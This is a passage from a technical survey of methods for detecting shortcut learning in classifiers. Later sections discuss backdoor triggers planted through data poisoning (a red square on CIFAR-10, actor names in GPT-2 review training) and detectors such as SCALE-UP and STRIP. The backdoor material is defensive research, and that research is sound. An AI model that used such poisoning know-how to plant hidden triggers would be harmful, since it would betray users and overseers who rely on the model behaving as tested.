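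Perturbation tests measure only how an edit changes the model's predictions. Erasing copyright tags from horse pictures might flip as many predictions as erasing the stripes from zebras, and the flip rate would not show that the stripes, unlike the tags, are part of the animal. The tester assumes beforehand that the edit leaves the right answer unchanged.

Some recent detectors from papers with "causal" in their titles also examine the model. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers. Before testing a candidate feature with counterfactual texts, it screens the feature on training examples that contain it but have the opposite label to the one it usually accompanies. Suppose a director's name usually appears in positive film reviews. If the classifier calls 60 of 200 negative reviews with the name positive (30%), but only 60 of 400 comparable reviews without it (15%), a two-proportion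 test gives z = 4.3, a difference far larger than chance would explain, and the name goes on to the counterfactual test. A name that appeared only in positive reviews could not be screened, because there would be no negative reviews containing it.

*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) applies the same idea to parts of a network. It reports average causal effects on the output above 0.34 for channels in "shortcut circuits" and below 0.05 for channels unrelated to the bias. One of these circuits links race to lighting conditions in generated faces. The effect size shows that the circuit affects the output, but the judgement that the link is spurious came from prior knowledge of the dataset.

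Interventions inside a network can also lead to wrong conclusions about the model. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied Distributed Alignment Search, a method that looks for directions in a network's activations that play the role of a variable in some algorithm. They found that it can combine spurious directions to imitate a feature the network doesn't implement. This happened in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, even when the search was limited to linear maps. A tester who changes activations should therefore confirm the result by changing the input where possible.

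### Testing recorded attributes against a graph

The three causal methods in the survey by Steinmann and colleagues start with the data. In *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, Zheng and Makar (2022) assume that a dataset comes with auxiliary labels, such as a patient's age and sex or the type of camera, and try to identify which labels mark shortcuts. Their running example is a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease, from photographs of the back of the eye.

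Zheng and Makar assume an anti-causal graph, in which the disease and some attributes produce the image. Camera quality and sex, for example, both affect how a retina looks in a photograph. Other attributes relate to the disease without directly affecting the image. High sugar intake can cause diabetes, and kidney disease often occurs alongside retinopathy. The network can exploit only attributes that affect the image, so Zheng and Makar need to separate these from the rest.

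They do this with two conditional independence tests for each attribute:

1. Test whether the attribute is related to the diagnosis once the other attributes are known. If not, discard it.
2. Test whether the image contains information about the attribute once the diagnosis and the other attributes are known. If so, keep it as a shortcut.

Camera quality should pass both tests if sicker patients were photographed with better cameras. Sugar intake passes the first test but fails the image test, because a photograph adds no information about it once the diagnosis and the other attributes are known.

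Independence tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows, and a photograph has many thousands. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network on half of the data to predict all the auxiliary labels from the image. They run the image test on the other half, using the network's few predictions instead of the pixels. If the predictions keep everything the image contains about each attribute, the test on the predictions agrees with the test on the pixels.

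That condition can be hard to meet. For binary attributes, the theory requires that some network of the chosen type predicts them with an error rate below the smallest group's share of the data. In the original Waterbirds dataset, the smallest group is waterbirds on land, at 1.2%, so a network would have to predict the background with an error rate below 1.2%.

A test of the method on a deep network used a modified version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts. The background matched the label in about 75% of images, and the presence of small black patches matched it in about 65%. Ten further attributes affected the label but not the images. With a ResNet-50, the reduced tests selected exactly the two shortcuts in all ten runs. Tests on the raw images selected both shortcuts in one run and only one shortcut in the other nine.

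This is strong evidence for the reduction step, although the correlations were much weaker than the original 95%. A stronger correlation leaves less variation in the background among birds with the same label, which makes the image test harder. The test fails for a perfect shortcut such as the waterbird signature. The label already determines whether the signature is present, so the image can add no information and the test would not flag the signature as a shortcut.

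Zheng and Makar exclude this case by assuming overlap, meaning that every combination of label and shortcut has some chance of occurring. They need overlap for repair as well, because they weight each training example by:

u = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v)

Here y is the label and v is the shortcut's value. In the original Waterbirds, a waterbird on land would get a weight of 14.7 and a waterbird on water 0.27. After weighting, waterbirds make up 23.2% of the pictures with each background, the same share as under intervention. If a combination never occurs in the data, there are no examples of it to weight.

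The method extends *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021), which used auxiliary labels to train a network to satisfy independences that a causal graph implies. That earlier method discouraged shortcuts that someone had already specified. Zheng and Makar add a search for shortcuts and, as in the earlier work, penalise internal representations that depend on them.

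Their medical test provides little evidence about detection, because the method had only one auxiliary label to choose from. They trained an Inception-V3 on real retinal photographs to which they had added black patches, and the patches were that label. When they reversed the patches' relation to the disease at test time, the repaired network had an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.69 for ordinary training. They describe this as vastly better, but the difference is only about one standard error if the reported uncertainties, 0.026 and 0.009, are standard errors, as stated in the text. The table's caption labels them as standard deviations, which would make the result more convincing.

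According to the survey, the method relies on a causal graph of the data, "allowing the model to detect shortcuts". This is slightly misleading. A user has to accept the general form of the graph but doesn't have to know which attributes affect the image. Also, no audited model takes part in the detection, because the tests run before anyone trains the final predictor. The tests find spurious correlations that a network could use in an image, but a trained network may ignore them, as the audio classifier apparently ignored the clock.

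### Estimating an attribute's effect on the label

AutoACER, a method by Kumar and colleagues, estimates how strongly each attribute affects the label and then trains a classifier in which the attribute has the same effect on the prediction. This avoids dividing attributes into spurious and relevant ones. Kumar and colleagues consider three causal graphs, which differ in whether the effect can be determined from the data.

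In the simplest, the label depends only on the input, as when people judge the sentiment of a tweet from its text. The effect then follows from two quantities:

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ_x P(Y | x) · P(x | do(A))

The dataset provides P(Y | x), and altered inputs provide P(x | do(A)). An image might be rotated, for example. For tweets, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to change the wording that indicated the author's race. In another graph, every attribute that causes the label is recorded, so the effect can be determined from ordinary data, without altered inputs. In the third, an unrecorded attribute also causes the label, so the effect cannot be determined in general.

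Since users rarely know which graph applies, the method uses the same estimators in all three cases. These estimators compare the label across values of the attribute while holding the rest of the input fixed, as if the input contained every confounder. The table gives a deep-learning estimator's estimates for attributes that should have no effect. The columns show how often the attribute agrees with the variable it is spuriously linked to. In the tweets, that variable is the label, and 50% means no correlation.

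| Data | Spurious attribute | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences, confounder recorded | Planted attribute | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic sentences, confounder hidden | Planted attribute | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Digits 3 and 4 | Rotation | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Tweets | Author's race | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

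The true effect is zero by construction in the top three rows, and Kumar and colleagues expect it to be zero for race. The estimates are good when the correlation is weak and poor when it is strong, which is when a network is most likely to learn the shortcut. Like the network, an estimator has few exceptions to learn from in the last column. Hiding the confounder worsens the estimates most. At 80% agreement, the estimate is 0.42 with the confounder hidden and 0.03 with it recorded.

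AutoACER then adds a penalty to the training loss for each attribute. If f(x) is the classifier's output and x′ the input with the attribute changed, the penalty is:

[(f(x) − f(x′)) − TE]²

If changing a digit's rotation moves the classifier's output from 0.9 to 0.3, the penalty is 0.36 with the correct effect of zero, but only 0.08 with the table's estimate of 0.31. With that wrong estimate, the penalty is smallest when rotation still has an effect of 0.31 on the output, so training favors keeping part of the shortcut.

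Kumar and colleagues prove that a classifier can avoid the shortcut even with wrong estimates, if relevant attributes rank far enough above spurious ones. Their proof covers a linear classifier with cleanly separated features and a simpler penalty, which shrinks each feature's weight in proportion to 1/|TE|. It doesn't cover the matching penalty above, which depends on the size of the estimates as well as their ranking.

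The experiments are more encouraging than this gap suggests. On the digits, AutoACER had a much lower ΔProb than the other methods at every correlation, with similar accuracy for most of them. The main alternative, by Mouli and Ribeiro, makes an all-or-nothing choice about which attributes are spurious. It missed the planted attribute in the sentences at high correlations and never detected the rotation of digits, so it did not correct those shortcuts. A graded estimate at least lets training reduce such shortcuts.

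The results on the tweets show why a method's effect on the model should be measured separately. The rival method correctly identified race as spurious and achieved the best average accuracy over the majority and minority groups, but its predictions depended more on race than an ordinary classifier's did. Judging by group accuracy would have led to the wrong conclusion that the method had removed the shortcut, when it had strengthened it.

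Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analyse the simpler penalty in a linear model. They prove that it reduces the weight of shortcuts, but it can also reduce the weight of relevant features. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, a penalty of strength λ leaves this share of a weight:

1 / (1 + λ/|TE|)

With λ = 0.1, a relevant feature with an effect of 0.5 keeps 83% of its weight. A shortcut with an estimated effect of 0.05 keeps 33%, but if its effect is mistakenly estimated at 0.31, it keeps 76%, and the penalty hardly distinguishes it from the relevant feature.

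AutoACER's estimators work on ordinary data and don't need a causal graph, but they are guaranteed to find the true effect only for some graphs. The training step needs altered versions of the inputs, so a user must be able to change each attribute realistically. The survey says AutoACER assumes interventional data for estimating causal relationships, while Hong and colleagues say it assumes complete knowledge of the causal structure. The AutoACER paper doesn't fully support either description.

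### Searching for a hidden common cause

Karlsson and Krijthe test whether a treatment T and an outcome Y have an unrecorded common cause beyond the recorded confounders X. A single dataset is generally not enough to determine this, but data from several environments can be, if their mechanisms vary independently of one another.

The test uses pairs of people from the same environment. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, but the records don't show which. Mild cases recover 80% of the time and severe ones 40%, and the treatment has no effect. Half of the hospitals give it to everyone, and the others give it only to severe cases. A treated patient has a 60% chance of recovery in a hospital that treats everyone, but 40% in one that treats only severe cases.

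Suppose we pick a treated patient and then look at another patient from the same hospital. If the second patient was also treated, there is an 80% chance that the hospital treats everyone, so the first patient's chance of recovery is 56%. If the second patient was untreated, the first patient's chance is 40%. The second patient's treatment is informative about the first patient's recovery because it is evidence of how ill the first patient was.

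This information disappears without confounding. If the more selective hospitals chose half of their patients at random, a treated patient would recover with a probability of 60% everywhere. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that, under their assumptions, hidden confounding exists exactly when this dependence remains for two people i and j:

T_j is not independent of Y_i, given T_i, X_i and X_j

The algorithm draws one pair from each environment, tests for this dependence across environments, and repeats the test with new pairs until it runs out of data. It then combines the p-values with Fisher's method. The sample size of each test is the number of environments, so ten hospitals give each test only ten pairs, however many patients they have. Combining the tests helps considerably, but they all reuse the same hospitals, so a chance association between treatment habits and recovery rates could recur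 in every test. Treating the tests as independent may therefore overstate the evidence when there are few hospitals.

Karlsson and Krijthe used simulated variables and tables built from US records of twin births, not a deep network. In the tables, the environments were states, and the researchers generated the treatments and outcomes. The test detected strong confounding more often than weak confounding and improved with more environments. In a simulation with 500 environments and no confounding, it kept false alarms to the intended 5%, while a simpler test raised more false alarms as the outcome's mechanism varied between environments.

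Adjusting for known confounders made the remaining ones harder to find. In the twin data, the test detected confounding less often after adjusting for four out of five confounders than after adjusting for two out of three, although both adjustments left out one confounder. Independence tests again lose power as the number of variables grows, and this method has no equivalent of Zheng and Makar's reduction step.

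To use the test on shortcuts, someone could let T be the presence of a metal token on an X-ray, Y the diagnosis, and the hospitals the environments. A positive result would suggest that the correlation between token and diagnosis comes at least partly from a hidden common cause. It wouldn't identify that cause, rule out an additional direct effect, or show that any network uses the token. The survey's statement that the method detects "hidden shortcuts" therefore goes further than the paper does.

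The method needs mechanisms that vary independently, but users don't need to know any of them in detail. The survey also says that the method needs a well-understood causal mechanism, which overstates the requirement. If hospitals that treat more patients also have better nurses, the test can falsely indicate confounding. It misses confounding if both the treatment's mechanism and the hidden confounder's distribution are the same in every environment. Karlsson and Krijthe suggest reading a positive result as evidence of confounding or of dependent mechanisms. They read a negative result as no confounding, but that is safe only if there are enough environments for the test to have detected it.

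### When the assumed graph is wrong

Zheng and Makar assume that the label helps to produce the image, while in Kumar and colleagues' most practical causal graph, the image produces the label. The right choice depends on how the dataset got its labels. If a radiologist diagnosed pneumonia by looking at the X-ray, the image caused the label. If the diagnosis came from a laboratory test, the disease caused both the test result and the shadow in the image.

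This difference can determine whether a method treats a relevant feature as a shortcut. Erasing the shadow from an X-ray could change a radiologist's label but not a laboratory result, so the shadow, like a hospital's mark, has zero effect on a label taken from the laboratory. A method that treats zero effect as a sign of a shortcut would then suppress evidence the network should use. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee results for anti-causal data.

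Zheng and Makar assume that the attributes that affect the image don't cause the label. Age breaks this assumption for many diseases, because it changes the body and also raises the risk of illness. Their tests detect dependence, which exists whether age causes the disease or is only correlated with it in the sample. The tests would therefore flag age as a shortcut, and the repaired network would no longer use a real risk factor. The tests don't show that age is irrelevant, though some users may still want to exclude it for fairness.

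Neither method can directly assess a feature that is missing from the records. If nobody noted which photographs carry a signature, independence tests cannot identify the signature and estimators cannot measure its effect. A recorded attribute correlated with the missing feature may serve as a substitute, such as the recorded source if all signed photographs came from one website. The user would then learn that the source matters, but not why. Karlsson and Krijthe's test does not require a record of the confounder, but it does require records of the treatment and outcome.

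### Shortcuts without a confounder

Removing every confounder would still not remove every shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of a chain A → B → C, in which a model predicts B from C. B causes C, so the two are correlated without a common cause, but the prediction fails when something else sets C.

In medicine, A might be an injury, B a collapsed lung and C a drain that doctors insert to treat it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, and 80 of those 100 have a drain, as do 10 of the other 900. A network that predicts a collapsed lung whenever it detects a drain would be correct for 89% of the patients with drains. If a new hospital takes its X-rays before treatment, none of them will show a drain. The network would then estimate every patient's risk at 2.2%, the rate among undrained patients in its training data, although the true rate is still 10%.

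Karlsson and Krijthe have a version of their test for two variables whose causal direction is unknown. Applied to the drain and the collapsed lung, it should correctly report no hidden confounding, but a user who equated confounders with shortcuts would wrongly conclude that the network was safe. Zheng and Makar's tests would probably flag the drain if someone had recorded it, because it is related to the diagnosis and visible in the image. However, their theory assumes that the disease doesn't cause the attribute, so it doesn't cover this case.

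## Methods that cross or fall outside the four families

Most methods for finding shortcuts fit exactly one of the four families, but some fit two and others fit none. These exceptions matter to anyone who uses a method's family to guess what the method requires.

### Two detectors that could change places

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a detector for backdoors, the hidden behaviours that attackers create by planting a trigger in training images and giving all those images the same target label. The trained model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger.

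SCALE-UP checks inputs while the model is in use. It multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps them at full brightness and has the model classify each copy. The score is:

SPC(x) = (number of copies with the same predicted label as x) / (number of copies)

SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values to make five brighter copies, then scores the image by the fraction of copies that keep the original label. If four of the five keep it, the score is 0.8. Multiplying by 11 turns every value above about 0.09 (on a scale from 0 to 1) into full brightness, which erases most of an ordinary picture and usually changes the prediction. If the picture contains a backdoor trigger, the prediction tends to stay the same, so SCALE-UP flags images that score above a chosen threshold.

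*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists the backdoor detector SCALE-UP under model utility, but by the survey's own definition it is a perturbation method. SCALE-UP alters the input and compares predictions, and it uses neither training behaviour nor accuracy. The survey discusses several other backdoor detectors under perturbation.

With SCALE-UP, an unchanged prediction is suspicious, whereas in most perturbation tests, such as erasing a copyright tag, a changed one is. SCALE-UP damages the whole picture, so if the prediction stays the same, something that survived the damage was enough to produce it. The frequency tests apply the same logic by deleting 95% of the spectrum and checking whether the network still recognises a zebra.

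Steinmann and colleagues list ShorT under perturbation, but it retrains the network many times and doesn't alter the X-rays. An auditor who can only send inputs to a model on someone else's server could therefore use SCALE-UP but not ShorT, although one would expect the opposite from the family names.

### Auditing the data without the model

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training the model they care about. A well-known example comes from natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI, where a system judges how a second sentence (the hypothesis) relates to the first (the premise). This should be impossible without the premise, so to check for shortcuts, an auditor trains a classifier on the hypotheses alone.

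*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that a simple text classifier reached about 67% accuracy on SNLI, a similar collection, and 53% on MultiNLI. Guessing among three equally common labels gives about 33%. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the label, including the negation words mentioned earlier.

The classifier in this test is used only for measurement, not for the real task. Its score shows that the hypotheses contain a spurious correlation, but a model that reads both sentences might not use it. A score near 33% wouldn't rule out spurious correlations in the dataset either. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) mentions another common one in this task, the overlap in wording between premise and hypothesis, which a classifier that never sees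 the premise cannot detect.

This kind of audit doesn't clearly fit any of the four families. The closest method is Zheng and Makar's, which also runs its independence tests before the final predictor is trained. Their method counts as causal because it starts from an assumed causal graph, so an audit that starts from plain statistics would not count as causal on that basis.

### Shortcuts in encrypted network traffic

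*Bias in the Shadows* presents BiasSeeker, a more general dataset audit. The paper applies it to the classification of encrypted network traffic, for example by the app or malware that produced it. Packet contents are unreadable, so a classifier has to use what remains visible, such as addresses, packet lengths and timing. Many of these fields reveal how the data was collected.

BiasSeeker extracts every field from the packets and scores its relation to the label. The score is based on mutual information I(X; Y), the amount by which knowing field X reduces uncertainty about label Y. Fields with many possible values can get a high I by chance, so the method uses an adjusted version:

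AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I])

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each variable, and E[I] is the mutual information expected if the labels were shuffled. An AMI of 0 means the variables agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means each determines the other. The background in the Waterbirds training set would score about 0.65.

A person then inspects the top-ranked fields and sorts the suspicious ones into categories. Addresses, ports and server names can leak the label directly. Sequence numbers and timestamps start from arbitrary values that stay similar within a session. Other fields, such as the TCP window size, depend on network conditions. The researchers checked the window size by comparing traffic from the same apps on a fast, stable connection and a slow one that lost packets. Its distribution differed between the two connections by 2.36 on a standard measure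 of divergence, compared with 0.06 for packet length.

The justification for BiasSeeker's ranking is that a model can exploit a field only if the field shares information with the label. This is true of a field used alone, but two fields can predict the label together even when neither does alone. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when two binary fields differ, and all four combinations are equally common. Each field then has zero mutual information with the label, so BiasSeeker would rank both at the bottom, although together they determine the label.

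The ranking also cannot show which fields a given model uses. To find out, the researchers blanked fields and retrained two classifiers, NetMamba (a large pre-trained network) and a decision tree. The table gives some of the accuracies as percentages. The Surfshark data come from 30 apps and the ransomware data from ten malware families.

| Fields set to zero | Surfshark, NetMamba | Surfshark, decision tree | Ransomware, NetMamba | Ransomware, decision tree |
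|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 96.6 | 39.1 | 38.1 |
| Addresses and ports | 94.1 | 95.8 | 28.7 | 27.2 |
| Server name | 97.8 | 96.0 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Sequence and acknowledgement numbers | 85.7 | 95.2 | 41.4 | 38.7 |

On the Surfshark data, blanking the sequence numbers lowered NetMamba's score by 10.5 points but the decision tree's by only 1.4. The data audit is the same for both models, so it could not have predicted this difference. But each Surfshark test set had only about 150 traffic flows, so changes of a point or two mean little even after averaging over three runs.

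In the *Bias in the Shadows* experiment, blanking addresses and ports lowered accuracy for both models on all six datasets. The paper claims the same for server names, but its own results show that NetMamba's accuracy on the Surfshark data went up. Its argument against deleting suspicious fields automatically is more convincing. A server name can be good evidence of which app someone is using but poor evidence of malware, which can change its servers to avoid detection.

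### Grouping a model's errors

Slice discovery searches labelled held-out examples for a slice, a group of similar examples on which a trained model does unusually badly. A person then looks at the slice and guesses what its members have in common.

FACTS works this way, but it first exaggerates the shortcut during training, so it relies on the utility family's usual assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn. A slice discovery method that takes an ordinary model as it is doesn't need that assumption. Such a method fits the family's name because it uses model performance, but the survey's description of the family doesn't really cover it.

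The method has to compare error rates between groups, because listing the errors alone would not work. Suppose a model misclassifies 40% of waterbirds on land and 5% of waterbirds on water. A held-out set of 1,113 waterbirds, in the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, would have 56 on land and 1,057 on water. The model would misclassify about 22 of those on land and 53 of those on water. Someone reading through these errors would see that about 70% of the birds were on water, and might conclude that land backgrounds were not the problem. To calculate the error rates, the method also has to find the waterbirds on land among the correct answers.

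A slice may indicate a shortcut, but blurred photographs or an unusual species can also form a group with many errors. Like ShortcutProbe, slice discovery has no errors to analyze if the shortcut never fails in the held-out data.

### Why a backdoor trigger is a shortcut

Steinmann and colleagues denote a trigger as f_adv, an adversarial feature that an attacker adds to the input features. It correlates with the target label in the training data but not in the real world, and it isn't a feature the model is meant to use for the task. The correlation is therefore spurious, and a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut.

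In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) added a small red square to 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and changed their labels to one class. This makes the square a semi-perfect shortcut, like a signature on some of the waterbird pictures.

A shortcut that nobody planted can also work like a backdoor, because an attacker can exploit it. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which deer antlers did the same for "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural backdoors in networks trained on clean data, including one activated by a very small patch. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US intelligence research programme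 on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans" and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can separate triggers from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. Lin and colleagues prove a similar result, that one can't tell from samples alone which feature governs the label. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of pasting hats onto pictures of cats. The labels were correct and the pictures fairly realistic, but a hat on another object then pushed the model towards "cat". A detector has no obvious basis for distinguishing these hats from any others.

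They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the model's expected output on an example with φ when k training examples contain it. The strength is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

To estimate g for the red square, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detector uses an approximation that needs less compute, and it flags the examples that contain the strongest feature. In a dataset nobody has attacked, that feature could be an accidental shortcut, which an auditor would want to find, or it could be legitimate. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that one more picture of a rare dog breed can quickly improve accuracy on that breed, so a person would still have to look at the flagged examples.

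### What backdoor detectors assume about the trigger

STRIP, a method by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, assumes that the trigger decides the prediction whatever else is in the picture. It blends each incoming image with, for example, 100 clean ones and averages the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = (1/N) Σ_n (−Σ_i y_i log₂ y_i)

Here y_i is the probability the model assigns to class i for the nth blend. In the paper's example with handwritten digits, the model classified an ordinary 8 as a different digit in most blends, but always classified an 8 with the trigger as a 7. The formula works because blending ordinary images usually spreads the model's probability across several classes. It doesn't directly measure how much the predicted class varies between blends, so a model that put all its probability on a different class for each blend would also have an H of zero.

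The user sets the threshold using clean images. With a small trigger on CIFAR-10, clean images had an average H of 0.97, and a threshold of 0.28 rejected 1% of them. At that threshold, STRIP caught all 2,000 test images with the trigger. With a square as the trigger on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of images with the trigger at the same false alarm rate.

Later attacks use triggers that are harder to describe. Guo and colleagues compared STRIP with SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10. The table gives some of the AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

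| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| Patch that varies in place and appearance (PhysicalBA) | 0.971 | 0.969 |
| Slight warping of the whole image (WaNet) | 0.475 | 0.918 |
| A different pattern in each image (ISSBA) | 0.498 | 0.945 |

SCALE-UP looks like the better candidate for detecting accidental shortcuts, which are often spread over the image. But all of these attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time, and an accidental shortcut seldom determines the prediction so reliably. A copyright tag might lead a model to label an ambiguous outdoor picture "horse" but not a picture of a kitchen. Gao and colleagues exclude triggers that work only on certain classes of image, and many accidental shortcuts probably have this limitation.

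Blending and brightening can also destroy the cue. If STRIP blends a picture of a waterbird on a lake with one of a forest, the result has both backgrounds, so the predictions of a model that relies on water may become uncertain. Their entropy would then not be low, because the blending diluted the cue.

Clean examples are also harder to obtain for unknown shortcuts than for backdoors. A defender against backdoors can hold out images without the trigger because the attacker controls the trigger, but nobody has a held-out set known to be free of a hospital mark that hasn't been identified. If 10% of both held-out and new X-rays carry the mark, a threshold that rejects the lowest 1% of held-out scores will also reject about 1% of new X-rays, so it can catch at most about a tenth of those with the mark.

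One version of SCALE-UP has a similar weakness. Guo and colleagues noticed that clean images of some classes kept their predicted labels unusually often, so they adjusted each score by the typical score for its class. This reduces false alarms when searching for planted triggers. But if a class scores high because most of its images share an accidental shortcut, the adjustment removes the evidence of that shortcut.

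Assumptions about learning speed may transfer more easily. The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a separate shortcut branch to the network, on the assumption that this branch will learn the poisoned samples early in training. LfF relies on a similar assumption about its biased network. In one test, an attacker designed triggers to prevent this early learning, but the branch still absorbed the poisoned samples first, and the attack succeeded only 0.01% of the time. Accidental shortcuts aren't designed to evade the defence, but one may appear in most of a class's samples, so the branch could also absorb much of the useful data.

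*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) suggests adapting backdoor defences to spurious correlations and vice versa, and notes that few studies have treated backdoors as spurious correlations. *SCALE-UP* counts as a shortcut detector only because backdoors resemble shortcuts, and the experiments in its main text don't test that resemblance because they use only planted triggers.

### Tracing a shortcut through a language model

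Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) combined several kinds of detection in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one of two actors' names into about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. The "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and the "bad" actor only in negative ones. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on test reviews.

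| True sentiment | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

Replacing the original name with the misleading one lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

To find out where in the network this happened, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching:

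1. Run the model on a review with the bad actor's name.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length, and store the output of each component.
3. Run the first review again, but replace one component's output with the stored one, and measure how much the gap between the scores for "positive" and "negative" changes.

A few attention heads in the last layers had most of the direct effect. Attention heads move information between words, and these heads turned what earlier layers had stored at the actor's name into evidence for a label. Eshuijs and colleagues then transferred only this pathway's activity from bad-actor reviews into reviews with a random name. On positive reviews, this reproduced 11.0 points of the 19.5-point drop in accuracy that the bad actor's name had caused, so a large part of the shortcut must work through other pathways.

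They used the result to build a detector, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). For each word or part of a word, it adds up over the important heads:

(attention the head pays to the word) × (push towards one label that the head reads from the word)

HTA separated the planted names from random ones about as well as LIME, an older method that fits a simple model to the predictions for thousands of altered texts. HTA left a wider gap between the scores of the two sets of names, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. It also needs one pass through the model, while LIME used 3,000.

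Switching off the heads reduced the average loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. Most of the remaining loss was in negative reviews with the good actor, which were still 11.3 points below those with the original name. Positive reviews with the bad actor were only 0.8 points below.

HTA's word scores are an explanation, while path patching perturbs the model's internal encoding. Eshuijs and colleagues also call path patching a causal intervention, but it measures an effect on the model, not whether an actor affects a film's quality. They knew that the actors' names were spurious because they had inserted them. They warn that a model can gather the meaning of a whole sentence at its final full stop, and HTA would then give the full stop a high score even though it isn't a shortcut.

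### Closed data and open tasks

GPT-2 was convenient to study because its parameters are public and the researchers controlled the reviews. The companies behind many current language models release neither the parameters nor the training data, so outsiders cannot follow losses during training, compute HTA scores or audit the data in the way that exposed shortcuts in SNLI. Causal methods would need records of how the text was produced, and few exist for text collected from the web. Outsiders can still change the prompt, so in practice they are left with perturbation methods.

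Open-ended tasks make shortcuts harder to define, because the definition depends on which features are relevant to the task. An actor's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, but it is the answer if the user asks who stars in the film. The same model handles both requests, so the name can't go on a permanent list of spurious features. Testers have to specify a task first, and their results apply only to that task.

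The tester also needs a way to compare answers. Flips between two labels are easy to count, but free-text answers can differ in wording and agree in substance. Because many systems give different answers to the same prompt, the control for a prompt edit is to repeat the original prompt and count how many answers change in substance.

Choosing what to change is even harder. A trigger of just three tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 125 trillion possible forms. Reese and colleagues point out that a trigger can also be an abstract concept or something earlier in the conversation, which no list of words would cover. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models and call the problem unsolved. They also found that detectors built for images often failed on text, and that adapting detectors to a new domain took considerable work even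 when the basic technique stayed the same.

The search is easier when a language model has a single task with fixed labels. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examines models that classify program code and reports that they learned natural backdoors from clean but biased data. Certain tokens triggered a particular label, and the paper concludes that these tokens caused the prediction rather than merely correlating with it. It therefore treats the backdoors as shortcuts and suggests remedying them by reducing bias in the data.

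## Which shortcuts each family reveals, and how to choose a method

A detector can fail because the shortcut produces no signal it can pick up, or because the tester lacks something the method needs. The table covers the first kind of failure. "E" marks a verdict based on an experiment, and "A" marks one inferred from the methods' assumptions.

| Shortcut | Model utility | Perturbation | Explanation-based | Causal |
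|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Rarely: no exceptions to separate (A), though a gradient score found planted spikes in time series (E) | Yes: an edit creates the missing exceptions (E) | Partly: heatmaps can show the cue, but also a cue that the model ignores (E) | No: the tests need every combination of label and feature (A) |
| Soft | Yes: exceptions have high losses or distinct early outputs (E) | Yes: an edit works at any strength of correlation (E) | Often: clustering can fail if exceptions are very few (E) | Yes, unless the correlation is very strong (E) |
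| Visible | Yes: people can name what a group shares (E) | Yes: people can see what to edit (E) | Yes: people recognised a copyright tag (E) | Yes, if recorded (E) |
| Invisible | Partly: the split works, but nobody can name it by eye (A) | Yes, if a filter or a record isolates the cue (E) | Heatmaps no (A), concept scores yes if labelled (E) | Yes, if recorded (A) |
| Local | Yes: losses don't depend on location (A) | Yes: easy to erase (E) | Yes: heatmaps show locations (E) | Yes: found planted patches (E) |
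| Diffuse | Yes: worked on coloured digits (E) | Harder: the edit may also remove relevant features (A) | Heatmaps did badly on blur, deeper layers better on colour casts (E) | Yes: found backgrounds (E) |
| Suspected | Yes, but the suspicion doesn't help the search (A) | Yes: the tester knows what to change (E) | Yes: concept scores test a named feature (E) | Yes, if recorded (E) |
| Unsuspected | Yes: SPARE led people to green leaves (E) | Seldom: someone must choose the edit (A), except in frequency searches (E) | Sometimes: clustering exposed image padding, but users shown single heatmaps did poorly (E) | Only if someone happened to record it (A) |
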